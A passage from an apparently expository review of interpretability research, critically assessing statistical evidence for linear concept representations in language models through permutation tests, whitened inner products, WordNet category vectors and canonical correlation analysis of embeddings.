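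A constant offset requires all the differences to be parallel, which is a much stronger condition than a nonzero average. Suppose that every difference for a concept has a cosine of 0.3 with the true concept direction and is otherwise unrelated to the others. Each difference is then about 73 degrees from that direction, so the differences are far from parallel. They would still lie far to the right of the random pairs in a histogram, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The experiment therefore supports a shared component for most of the concepts but does not establish the exact offset in the definition.

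### Permuted labels and split halves

Random pairs are also a lenient baseline, because they differ from counterfactual pairs in many ways besides the concept. A random pair from LLaMA-2's vocabulary may be a word fragment and a punctuation mark, while a counterfactual pair is two related words.

A permuted-label check keeps the words and the pairs but randomly decides which word in each pair counts as the first. Swapping the words reverses the sign of their difference, so a consistent offset averages out over many random swaps. The test statistic could be the length of the average difference, or the average projection of each pair's difference onto the direction computed from the other pairs. The p-value is the share of sign patterns that give a statistic at least as large as the true one does.

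With $n$ pairs there are $2^n$ sign patterns, but reversing all the signs leaves either statistic unchanged, so only $2^{n-1}$ patterns are distinct. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 0.125 for four pairs and 0.0625 for five. The possessive pronouns have four pairs and the prefix "un-" has five, so neither could reach significance at the 5 per cent level, however clear its histogram looks. With a Bonferroni correction for 27 concepts, a concept would need at least 11 pairs to reach significance, and five of the concepts have fewer.

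The sign patterns are equally likely under the null only if the pairs are independent, and pairs that share a word are not independent. One of the concepts matches things with their colours, as in "ant" and "black", and some colours presumably recur among its 21 pairs. Even if the word vectors were orthogonal and equally long, "black" minus "ant" and "black" minus "coal" would have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain the vector for "black". Leaving out one pair at a time does not remove this overlap. A researcher would have to group the pairs that share a word and leave out, or swap, each group as a whole.

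A split-half check measures how reproducible the direction is. The researcher divides the pairs at random into two halves, computes a direction from each and takes the cosine between the two directions. In the example where each difference has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction, halves of 16 pairs each would give directions with a cosine of about 0.61. If the differences had no common component, the cosine would be near zero. The average direction can be real even when the individual differences are far from parallel, so it is best to report the cosine between halves alongside the cosine for individual differences. A high split-half cosine does not show that the direction represents the intended concept, since pairs whose words differ consistently in frequency as well as gender would give a reproducible mixture of the two.

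There is also a theoretical reason to expect offsets. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden discrete variables, the concepts $c$, generate both a text $x$ and its next token. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained to predict the next token has activations of the form

$$h(x)\approx A\left[\log p(c=c_i\mid x)\right]_i+b.$$

Each entry of the vector in brackets is the log probability of one combination $c_i$ of concept values given the text. The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ are the same for all texts. Suppose two texts differ only in one two-valued concept and the probabilities of the concepts multiply. All the terms for the other concepts then cancel when we subtract one activation from the other. If each text determines the concept equally clearly, the difference is a constant offset, which is a multiple of a fixed vector.

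The theorem applies only if training recovers the true probabilities, the text and next token together nearly determine the concepts, and the probabilities of the concepts change little from one token to another. The hidden variables also need not be ones that people have names for. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of dimensions. For example, 30 binary concepts have about a billion combinations, which $A$ has to map into a few thousand dimensions. The theorem explains why offsets could be common, but experiments are needed to show whether gender or tense has one in a given model.

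### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues measured projections and angles with what they call the causal inner product, because the ordinary dot product between output vectors is arbitrary. Multiplying every $\gamma(y)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every $h$ by $A^{-\top}$ can change the angles between output vectors without changing the model's predictions. The dot product between attention keys is arbitrary for the same reason.

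They choose among the possible inner products by requiring that causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently, have orthogonal directions. English versus French is separable from male versus female, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender. English versus French is not separable from English versus Russian.

Finding an inner product that makes thousands of concept directions orthogonal would require knowing those directions already, so Park and colleagues add an assumption about words. Let $v_W$ and $v_Z$ be the steering vectors for two separable concepts, and draw a token uniformly from the vocabulary. The dot products $v_W^\top\gamma$ and $v_Z^\top\gamma$ measure how much adding each steering vector favours that token. If knowing that a random word is French says little about whether it is masculine, the two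 numbers should be uncorrelated:

$$v_W^\top\Sigma\,v_Z=0,\qquad \Sigma=\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma).$$

Let $\bar\gamma_W$ and $\bar\gamma_Z$ be the directions from the word pairs, and set $v_W=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$ and $v_Z=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$. The condition becomes $\bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z=0$, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ defines an inner product with the required property. This inner product is the ordinary dot product of the output vectors after whitening.

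For example, suppose output vectors have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1. The directions (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6, but their causal inner product is $2\cdot2/4-1\cdot1=0$, so they are orthogonal under that inner product.

This choice isn't unique, because even with the assumption about words, one free parameter per dimension remains, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues took the simplest option and said they had no principled reason to prefer it.

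In LLaMA-2, most pairs of separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Most were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary dot product, which surprised the authors, but the direction from frequent to infrequent words overlapped with many others. The causal inner product removed this overlap. In a second model, Gemma 2B, the causal inner product captured the relations between concepts, while the ordinary dot product did not.

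*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers some support for whitening from an experiment that doesn't rely on angles. It describes training sparse autoencoders on output vectors. These networks learn, without labels, to rewrite vectors as sums of a few directions. Without whitening, the learned directions had no coherent meaning, judging by the words that activate each one most strongly.

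Park and colleagues then used the same directions for reading and steering. The direction from French to Spanish words separated random French and Spanish passages from Wikipedia, but the gender direction did not. This test goes beyond the word vectors because the activations come from natural text. However, a model that predicts the next word well has to favour French words after French text, so the result mostly follows once French words share a component that Spanish words lack.

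To test steering, they used 15 sentence openings likely to be followed by "king". For "Long live the", they added increasing multiples of the gender vector to the final activation. At a multiple of 0.2, "queen" was the most likely next word, and at 0.3 "king" had dropped out of the top five. The odds of "King" relative to "king" barely changed, as expected if gender and capitalization are separable.

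This evidence is weaker than it looks because the intervention comes after the model's last layer. Adding $\alpha v_W$ to $h$ changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by exactly $\alpha v_W^\top(\gamma(\text{queen})-\gamma(\text{king}))$ in every sentence, and anyone can calculate this number from the output vectors without running the model. Likewise, the lack of effect on capitalization follows directly from the two directions being nearly orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which applies the causal inner product to bilingual word pairs, accordingly describes such interventions as a diagnostic of effects on the output scores.

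### Categories without opposites

Many concepts have no counterfactual pairs. "Dog" is an animal, but no word is the non-animal version of "dog". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to categories such as "animal", using centred and whitened output vectors $g(y)$.

Adding a vector $\ell$ for "animal" to an activation should make animal words more likely without changing their odds relative to one another. It changes the log odds of "dog" against "cat" by $\ell^\top(g(\text{dog})-g(\text{cat}))$, so this must be zero. The same holds for every pair of animals, so all animal words have the same dot product with $\ell$. By the same argument, all other words share a single, lower value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The resulting vector has a natural length, unlike the gender direction.

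No real category satisfies this exactly, so they look for the direction along which a category's words lie far from the origin but close to one another. Let $m_w$ be the mean of the whitened vectors for the words in category $w$, and let $\Sigma_w$ be their conditional covariance. The estimate is

$$\ell_w=(\tilde g_w^\top m_w)\,\tilde g_w,\qquad \tilde g_w=\frac{\Sigma_w^{-1}m_w}{\lVert\Sigma_w^{-1}m_w\rVert}.$$

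The second formula gives the direction, and the first sets the length so that the category's words project, on average, onto the tip of $\ell_w$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_w^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions along which the category's words vary. For example, if the mean were (2, 2) and the two variances were 4 and 1, the direction would be proportional to (0.5, 2), so the second coordinate would count four times as much as the first. A category has far fewer words than the space has dimensions, so Park and colleagues estimated $\Sigma_w$ with shrinkage.

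The categories came from WordNet, a database in which experts arranged English words in a hierarchy (a carnivore is a mammal, and a mammal is an animal). The tests covered more than 900 noun and verb categories, 593 of them nouns, on Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and representations with 2,048 dimensions. The noun analysis was repeated on LLaMA-3 8B.

To check that the vectors exist, they estimated each one from 70 per cent of a category's words and tested it on the other 30 per cent. Each word's score was $g(y)^\top\ell_w/\lVert\ell_w\rVert^2$, which averages 1 for the training words by construction. Held-out words scored close to 1 for most categories, and random words scored close to 0. Shuffling the output vectors among the words, which keeps each category's word list but makes the vectors arbitrary, lowered the held-out scores to about 0. The mean $m_w$ also worked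 as an estimate, but its scores varied more from word to word.

This held-out test is the strongest result in the study, but it does not show what the words have in common. Every noun category consists of English nouns that the model stores as one token. If the random words came from the whole vocabulary, which includes word fragments and foreign words, a direction shared by all common English nouns would also put held-out animal words near 1 and random words near 0. Shuffling vectors only among nouns would be a stricter baseline.

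Such a noun direction is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would make all the category vectors alike, whereas the cosine between two category vectors was higher for categories that are closer together in WordNet. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird", for example, should share a component for "animal". The vectors for siblings like these became nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Those for parents and children, such as "animal" and "mammal", remained similar because the words for mammals are also among the words for animals, so only the similarity between siblings is evidence about the model.

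Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector for the contrast between two broad categories changes the log odds for words in that contrast and for a contrast between two subcategories. They scaled each added vector to length 1.

| Contrast added | Mean change in its own log odds | Subcategory contrast | Mean change in its log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 |
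| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal to food | 0.38 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete to player | −0.15 |

The standard deviations across word pairs were between 0.9 and 1.6. Compared with this variation, the effect is large on the broad contrast and small on the subcategories.

However, arbitrary words would produce the same pattern, because Park and colleagues estimated the vectors for this calculation from all the words, including those they then measured. If the whitened vectors are all orthogonal, with squared length 2,048, then the difference between the means of two arbitrary sets of $n$ words, scaled to length 1, changes the log odds between the sets by $\sqrt{2\cdot2048/n}$. That is about 14 for sets of 20 words, 9 for sets of 50 and 5 for sets of 150. The log odds within either set don't change. The numbers in the table are therefore about as large as chance would produce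 for categories of ordinary size. The held-out test supports a real effect on new words, because its scores would have collapsed if chance had produced the vectors.

### Near-orthogonality by default

The hierarchy leads to a prediction about angles. If all animal words have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$, then the average mammal word has the same dot product with it as the average animal word. The step from the animal mean to the mammal mean is therefore orthogonal to $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. Park and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for the category vectors themselves:

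$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\perp\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}.$$

They also prove that the contrast between plants and animals is orthogonal to the contrast between mammals and birds, and that successive steps down the hierarchy are orthogonal to each other. In Gemma and LLaMA-3, the cosines were close to zero, as predicted.

In high dimensions, cosines tend to be close to zero whether or not the theory is true. Lee and colleagues credit this objection to Golechha and Nandi (2024) and add that Golechha and co-authors later showed that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability. The objection applies to both the word pairs and the noun categories.

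Whitening makes a typical pair of vectors nearly orthogonal. For any centred set of vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, the average squared dot product between two vectors drawn at random is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. After whitening, $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, so this average and the average squared length both equal $d$, the number of dimensions. A typical dot product is therefore about $\sqrt d$ and a typical cosine about $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.022 for Gemma. This holds for any vocabulary that spans the space, including one of random vectors.

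Before whitening, the typical cosine can be much larger. It would be about 0.5 if one direction held half the total variance and the other 2,047 shared the rest equally. So there are two possible explanations for the finding that concepts in Gemma are orthogonal under the causal inner product but not under the ordinary one. The causal inner product may reveal how the model separates concepts, or whitening may have removed a few dominant directions that all the words shared. Both explanations are also possible for the noun hierarchy, where Park and colleagues found that the predicted orthogonality disappeared when they centred the vectors without whitening them.

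The relation between parent and child holds for arbitrary categories too. Park and colleagues give the algebra themselves in an appendix. Let a parent category have $n$ words, $a$ of which belong to the child, and suppose that all word vectors are orthogonal with squared length $d$, as they nearly are for random vectors after whitening. Let $m_w$ and $m_z$ be the mean vectors of the parent and the child. Only the $a$ shared words contribute to the dot product of the means:

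$$m_z^\top m_w=\frac{1}{a\,n}\cdot a\,d=\frac dn,\qquad m_w^\top m_w=\frac{1}{n^2}\cdot n\,d=\frac dn.$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$(m_z-m_w)^\top m_w=0.$$

This does not depend on what the words mean. In their example, the child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent category adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". They compute the reported category vectors with the discriminant formula instead of the mean, but note that the two are similar.

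For means, part of the result needs neither whitening nor high dimensions. Suppose that the subcategories divide up the parent, with shares $p_z$ of its words. The parent's mean is then the weighted average of the subcategories' means, so

$$\sum_z p_z\,(m_z-m_w)^\top m_w=0$$

for any vectors at all. The dot products average to zero automatically, and only their scatter around zero could count against the theory.

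The discriminant formula itself also pushes the parent vector towards being orthogonal to the contrasts among its children. The conditional covariance of animal words includes the differences between mammals, birds and fish, and multiplying by the inverse of this covariance shrinks the part of $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ that lies along those differences.

Park and colleagues tried to rule out a trivial explanation with two controls. In the first, they replaced each category's real parent with a random category $r$ and found cosines far from zero. Lee and colleagues, who present this comparison as a response to the objection, consider it nearly empty. If $\ell_z$ and $\ell_r$ are unrelated, then $\ell_z^\top\ell_r\approx0$, and

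$$(\ell_z-\ell_r)^\top\ell_r\approx-\lVert\ell_r\rVert^2.$$

This is negative only because $\ell_r$ has nonzero length. If the two vectors are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71. The control shows that a random category isn't the child's parent, but the shared words alone would produce that result.

The second control is better. Shuffling the output vectors left the cosines near zero, as the algebra predicts, so Park and colleagues estimated the vectors again from a separate random 70 per cent of each category's words. This meant that the parent's words no longer included all of the child's. The cosines stayed close to zero for the real output vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Park and colleagues describe a cosine of this size as highly nontrivial in a high-dimensional space and conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

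The −0.2 has a simple explanation, though. On average, only 70 per cent of the words in the child's sample also appear in the parent's sample. For arbitrary orthogonal vectors, this changes $m_z^\top m_w$ to 0.7 times $m_w^\top m_w$, and the cosine becomes

$$\frac{-0.3}{\sqrt{n/a-0.4}}.$$

The cosine is −0.24 when the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.19 when it has three times as many. Real categories can avoid this shift if their words share a common component, because that component appears in both means whichever words are sampled. If a tenth of each word vector's squared length is common to the whole parent category, and the samples contain 100 parent words and 50 child words, the cosine is about −0.07 instead of −0.24, even if nothing distinguishes the child from the rest of the parent category.

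The second control therefore shows that words in a real category share a component, which the held-out words had already shown more directly. It provides little evidence that the model arranges parents and children at right angles for the reason the theory gives, because a component specific to mammals would be nearly orthogonal to the animal vector even if it pointed in a random direction. Cosines near zero do exclude the possibility that mammals as a group are much "more animal" than other animals, but even this evidence is limited because the estimator reduces such differences.

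A similar objection applies to the claim that categories form geometric shapes. Park and colleagues represent a category with $k$ values as a polytope whose corners are the $k$ vectors, and argue that for natural categories it should be a simplex, the generalization of a triangle. Any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and $k$ random points in 2,048 dimensions form a simplex as long as $k$ is at most 2,049. We therefore learn almost nothing about the model from finding that mammals, birds and fish form a triangle.

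Departures from orthogonality are more informative than orthogonality, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal by default. The similarity of sibling categories is one example. Among the word pairs in LLaMA-2, the direction from lower to upper case overlapped with every language contrast except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French and Spanish have similar capitalization rules, while English and German each have their own. Some other overlaps are less interesting. The steps from "add" to "adds" and from "add" to "adding" would overlap even if the word vectors were arbitrary, because both start from the same word.

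Later work on hierarchies keeps the similarities but relies less on exact right angles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the category method can't handle a name like "Babe Ruth", which takes several tokens, so it proposes linear maps for hierarchies of entities in the intermediate layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the geometry to how often words appear near one another in text. In the vectors of word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, the first principal components separate the broad branches of WordNet, and later ones separate the finer branches. The same pattern appears in the representations of large language models. On this account, the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't have to come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

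## Attributes and embeddings compared by canonical correlation

The centroid test handles one concept at a time, but most sentences express several. A request for an adventure film at a particular cinema in Newark mentions a genre, a cinema and a place. Canonical correlation analysis can test all of these at once because it compares two sets of variables. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole item, such as a sentence or a person. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used canonical correlation analysis to test whether embeddings reflect labelled attributes. They then tested whether the sum of one vector per attribute predicts the embedding of a combination that was not used to estimate those vectors.

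### Whitening both sides

Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per item and one column per attribute, containing 1 where the item has the attribute and 0 where it doesn't. Let $U$ hold the items' embeddings in the same order. After centring the columns of both, write $\Sigma_{AA}$ and $\Sigma_{UU}$ for their covariances and $\Sigma_{AU}$ for the cross-covariance, whose entries are the covariances between each attribute and each embedding coordinate. Canonical correlation analysis whitens both sides and takes the SVD of the result:

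$$\Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{AU}\,\Sigma_{UU}^{-1/2}=\sum_k \rho_k\,p_k q_k^\top.$$

The singular values $\rho_k$ are the canonical correlations, which lie between 0 and 1. The weights $\Sigma_{AA}^{-1/2}p_k$ combine an item's attributes into one score, the weights $\Sigma_{UU}^{-1/2}q_k$ combine its embedding coordinates into another, and $\rho_k$ is the ordinary correlation between the two scores. Each successive pair of scores has the highest correlation possible among scores uncorrelated with those in earlier pairs.

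If the attributes are the values of a single concept, $\rho_k^2$ is the squared singular value of the whitened centroid matrix. This value was 0.93 for the six activations in the earlier worked example, so their canonical correlation is about 0.96. When attributes overlap, whitening the attribute side also stops two attributes that often occur together, such as a film's genre and the name of a cinema, from counting twice.

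### Correlations under shuffled pairings

Guo and colleagues' main dataset consists of 2,458 sentences from dialogues in which people ask for services. Each sentence is labeled with three or four of 47 concepts, such as location or genre. They embedded the sentences with three models: SBERT, a small model trained for this purpose; an OpenAI embedding model that the paper calls GPT; and Llama 2 7B. For SBERT and Llama, the embedding is the average of the final-layer activations over all tokens.

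The paper also covers word2vec vectors and 6,040 users of the film-rating site MovieLens. Each user's 50-dimensional embedding is derived only from film ratings, so any trace of gender or age in it must come from the person's taste in films.

To get a null distribution, Guo and colleagues shuffled the rows of $A$, which gives each item the attributes of another, and recomputed the correlations. They did this 100 times for sentences and users and 50 times for words. The real correlations were higher than the shuffled ones in every dataset. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just below 0.01, with 100 shuffles and about 0.02 with 50. For MovieLens users, the first few correlations were about three times the shuffled ones. These correlations were also about 1.5 times as high after 300 passes through the training data as after 5.

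Canonical correlations in shuffled data are far from zero when embeddings have many dimensions. With $N$ items and $m$ dimensions, their squares average $m/(N-1)$, provided that $N$ is large enough. The typical shuffled correlation is therefore about 0.09 for the MovieLens users, 0.40 for SBERT (384 dimensions), and 0.79 for the OpenAI model (1,536 dimensions). Since no correlation can exceed 1, the real values for the OpenAI model cannot be three times the shuffled ones. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on the method, warns for this reason against comparing canonical correlations between sets of different sizes.

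Guo and colleagues left Llama out of this analysis because its embeddings have too many dimensions. If the number of items $N$ is less than the embedding dimension $m$ plus the number of attributes $n$, then $m+n-N$ of the sample correlations equal exactly 1, as *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) points out. For Llama, $4{,}096+47-2{,}458$ is 1,685, but there are only 47 correlations. All 47 would therefore equal 1 for the real pairing and for every shuffle, so the test could not have distinguished between them.

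These shuffles test the null hypothesis that the embeddings are independent of the whole list of attributes. Rejecting it shows that some combination of attributes is associated with the embeddings, but not which one. For correlations after the first, Winkler and colleagues showed that the simple shuffle gives too many false positives. Concepts are also associated with topics. Cinema names presumably appear only in requests about films, so an embedding that merely separated those requests from the rest would correlate with the label "cinema name". Shuffling labels only among sentences on the same topic would be a stricter test.

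### Adding up attribute vectors

A high canonical correlation doesn't mean that attributes combine by addition. Suppose an embedding has one dimension, which is 1 if an item has both of two attributes and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the canonical correlation between the attributes and the embedding is 0.82. If the attributes combined by addition, the value for "both" would equal the value for the first alone, plus the value for the second alone, minus the value for neither. That sum is 0, but the true value is 1. Predicting any of the four values from the other three in this way gives an error of 1.

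The second test in Guo and colleagues can detect such failures. The 2,458 sentences contain 90 different combinations of concepts, and the mean embedding of each combination becomes one row of $U$. For each combination $i$, they remove its row and find, by least squares, the matrix $X$ of concept vectors whose sums best reproduce the other 89 rows. The prediction is the sum of the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination:

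$$\hat u_i=a_iX,\qquad X=A_{-i}^{+}\,U_{-i},$$

where $a_i$ is the combination's row of $A$ and $A_{-i}^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the remaining rows. Two of their scores are the cosine between the predicted and the true embedding, and Hits@5, the share of combinations whose true embedding is among the five nearest to the prediction.

A cosine is hard to interpret alone, because some models' embeddings all point in similar directions. To compare layers, Guo and colleagues therefore divide the gain over shuffled pairings by the largest possible gain, one minus the shuffled cosine. The table gives values normalized this way for all three models.

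| Model | Cosine, real | Cosine, shuffled | Normalized gain | Hits@5, real | Hits@5, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.041 |
| OpenAI (GPT) | 0.775 | 0.494 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.936 | 0.815 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.047 |

Adding concept vectors clearly predicts much about a new combination, but the ranking of the models is less clear. Guo and colleagues describe Llama's improvement over shuffled pairings as less substantial. That is true of the raw cosines and Hits@5, but Llama's normalized gain is the largest of the three. The Hits@5 scores correspond to 53, 51 and 47 of the 90 combinations, so the models differ by at most six combinations.

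The same caution applies to the layers of SBERT. Guo and colleagues report that additivity increases through the layers and then drops abruptly at the last one, where the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78. But the shuffled cosine falls further, from 0.83 to 0.49. The normalized gain rises from 0.49 at the input layer to 0.66 at layer 5, then falls more mildly to 0.56 at layer 6. Hits@5 peaks at 0.66 in layer 4 and changes by only three combinations between layers 5 and 6.

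To follow the effect of training, they used MultiBERTs, a family of language models with saved copies from several stages of training. Between 20,000 and 2 million steps, the cosine rose from 0.88 to 0.95, which they take as a sign of growing additivity. But most of this rise also occurred in the shuffled pairings, and the normalized gain rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. Before any training, the normalized gain was 0.02, which suggests that training creates the additive structure. Retrieval, however, worked almost as well in the untrained network, with a Hits@5 of 0.44 compared with 0.48 at the end of training.

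Shuffled pairings are also an easy baseline to beat, because many combinations overlap. If one combination has three concepts and another has the same three plus a fourth, copying the first one's embedding might predict the second's quite well. Guo and colleagues don't report how well copying the most similar combination would do, so it is unclear how much of the score depends on addition.

Addition works better in a more controlled setting. *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a version of SBERT to embed 1,000 sentences, built on a single template from every combination of ten subjects, ten verbs and ten objects. The sum of a subject, a verb and an object vector had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embedding of the held-out sentence, and identified that sentence among the 1,000 in 99.5 per cent of cases. No shuffled pairing identified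 more than 0.4 per cent. The paper's discussion section gives lower similarities, of 77 per cent between composed and actual embeddings and 64 per cent for sentences left out of the fit. Every word in a held-out sentence appears in 99 others, so the method can estimate its vector well. The attributes are also the actual words, whereas "location" in the later study covers any place name.

With word2vec, adding vectors for a word's root and suffixes predicted the word's own vector much less accurately. For 278 words, including "weightily" and "theatrically", the predictions had a mean cosine of 0.44 with the true vectors. Their squared error was 9 per cent below the lowest error in the shuffled trials.

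In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested whether additivity matters for performance in image models, using images that vary in properties such as shape, colour and position. They took the centroid of each value as its vector and measured how much of the variance in the embeddings is explained by sums of these vectors, after whitening and discarding every direction that linear probes for the concepts don't use. The sums explained 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. In models with more additive embeddings, probes trained on a tenth of the combinations were more accurate on unseen combinations.

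Uselis and colleagues also prove that embeddings must be additive, meaning sums of one vector per concept, if probes for two-valued concepts generalize perfectly from any suitable set of training combinations and always give the same probabilities. The real models fall well short of these conditions.

### Alignment between layers

Canonical correlation also extends to more than two sets of variables. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the generalized version without concept labels to find structure that a model's layers share. They gave language models descriptions such as "dried grape", preceded by up to 48 worked examples, and recorded the activations from which the models predicted the word ("raisin").

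Let $X_\ell$ be the centred matrix of activations at layer $\ell$, with one row per description. For each layer they compute

$$P_\ell=X_\ell\left(X_\ell^\top X_\ell+\lambda I\right)^{-1}X_\ell^\top$$

and then find the eigenvalues of $S=\sum_\ell P_\ell$. With $\lambda=0$, $P_\ell$ projects onto all the scores that linear functions of layer $\ell$ can assign to the descriptions. A score available from every layer then has an eigenvalue equal to the number of layers. With two layers, the largest eigenvalues are $1+\rho_k$, where the $\rho_k$ are the ordinary canonical correlations.

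Xu and colleagues built the null distribution by shuffling the rows of each layer independently, 500 times. This preserves the covariance within each layer but pairs one description's activation at layer 40 with another's at layer 41. The rank is the number of eigenvalues that exceed the 95th percentile of their shuffled counterparts. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median rank over five runs was 1,180.

Unlike the test in Guo and colleagues, these shuffles test the hypothesis that the layers are aligned only by chance. That hypothesis is almost certainly false for any language model of this type, because each layer adds its output to the previous activation instead of replacing it. Information about a description's length would pass from layer to layer just as its meaning does, so rejecting the null doesn't show that the shared subspace is "conceptual", as Xu and colleagues call it.

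The rank is also hard to interpret because the models have more dimensions (2,048 to 8,192) than there were descriptions (at most 1,854). As with Llama's sentence embeddings, the test would be useless without a correction, because if $\lambda$ were zero, every eigenvalue would equal the number of layers for both real and shuffled data. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for numerical stability, so as their formula stands, the test can distinguish real from shuffled data only because of this small constant. Reducing each layer to its leading principal components first would avoid the problem.

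The shared subspace has rank 1,180, which is at least 64 per cent of the dimensions the data could fill, because 1,854 centred activations span at most 1,853 of the 8,192 dimensions. Shuffling leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged, so if the first ones are higher than their shuffled counterparts, later ones must be lower. The rank therefore mostly marks where the two sorted lists cross.

The evidence that this subspace affects the model's predictions comes from interventions. Xu and colleagues replaced the description with a wrong one, then patched in the part of the original activation that lay inside the subspace. At about layer 42, this restored 98 per cent of the lost log probability of the right word, far more than patching random subspaces of the same size. However, a random subspace of 1,180 dimensions contains on average only a seventh of the variance, and the shared subspace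 presumably contains much more. Patching the leading principal components would be a fairer comparison.

### Two objections to statistical versions of the hypothesis

Lee and colleagues cite the work of Guo and colleagues as one of the few attempts to treat linear representation as a statistical hypothesis, and raise two objections to this approach. The first is that rejecting a null hypothesis doesn't establish linear structure. For example, rejecting the hypothesis that embeddings follow a multivariate normal distribution is little evidence about whether any concept is linearly represented.

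This objection limits what the canonical correlations show, but they are still informative. The statistic is linear, so a correlation that is truly above zero means that a linear function of the embedding predicts some combination of attributes better than a constant would. It doesn't mean that each attribute has its own direction or that attributes add up, as the example with a correlation of 0.82 shows. The 2023 paper notes that rejecting the null hypothesis does not prove the alternative.

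The additive prediction answers the objection better because it measures how well a particular linear model predicts new combinations. The evidence is the size of the score rather than its p-value, because shuffling breaks every link between attributes and embeddings, and even attributes that combine in a partly nonadditive way will usually score better than shuffled ones. In the 2023 MovieLens experiments, adding gender and age vectors identified the right group of users 79 per cent of the time. Adding gender, age and occupation vectors did so 23 per cent of the time, with many more groups to choose from. Both results had p-values below 0.01.

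A direct test of additivity would take the sum as the null hypothesis and check whether the mean embeddings of the combinations differ from the predicted sums by more than expected from averaging a limited number of sentences. Guo and colleagues don't run this test, and the errors they report could come from interactions between concepts, missing concepts or noise.

Lee and colleagues' definition requires a linear map from the embedding to the concept, but the additive model maps concepts to embeddings. Even perfect additivity therefore wouldn't be enough to satisfy the definition. If two concepts had identical vectors, sums of concept vectors could predict every embedding perfectly, but no probe could tell the two concepts apart.

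Their second objection is that the null hypothesis itself assumes something about how the data arise. Their examples are a study that assumes a particular distribution on a sphere and the Monte Carlo simulation in Guo and colleagues. But in Guo and colleagues, "Monte Carlo" only means drawing random shuffles, which requires no model of how embeddings are distributed. One reason to shuffle is to avoid such a model, since the standard formulas for canonical correlation require normally distributed data and are sensitive to outliers, as *A technical review of canonical correlation analysis for neuroscience applications* explains.

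Shuffling assumes that the items are exchangeable, and these may not be. The sentences come from dialogues, and two sentences from the same dialogue are likely to share a topic and several concept labels. If they do, the shuffled correlations are too small unless the researcher shuffles labels between whole dialogues.

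## Arithmetic concepts: the permutation test

Two-digit arithmetic gives researchers more control over the inputs than dialogues do. The operands 0 to 99 form only 10,000 pairs, and a fixed rule determines each label, such as the carry or the parity of the answer, from the pair. Kumar and colleagues ran the centroid test on 108 such labels at five layers of each of three models.

### Problems, layers and concepts

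Each prompt consists of the instruction "Output ONLY a number." and a problem such as 23+17=, with an asterisk instead of the plus sign for multiplication. Without the instruction, GPT-J and Pythia often continued with other text. The wording matters because only correctly answered problems enter the analysis. In Kumar and colleagues' data, GPT-J answered 84 per cent of the additions correctly, Pythia 77 per cent and Llama 99.6 per cent. All three models correctly answered at least 91 per cent of the multiplication problems with single-token answers. In *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025), which used a bare "A+B=" prompt and operands from 0 to 100, GPT-J answered only 56 per cent of the additions correctly.

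Kumar and colleagues took activations at the final equals sign, after layers 4, 8, 14, 20 and 24 of GPT-J's 28 layers and after layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 28 of the 32 layers in both Llama and Pythia. They stopped before the last layers, where they expected the activation to reflect mostly the token the model is about to output.

There is good evidence that the models work out the answer at this position. In the early layers of Llama 3 8B, Mamidanna and colleagues replaced each token's activation with an average over many problems that contained the same token, which kept it from receiving information about the other tokens. Accuracy on sums of three numbers stayed high when they did this for the first 15 layers and collapsed when they added one more. After those 15 layers, the final token needed to receive information from the other positions in only two layers.

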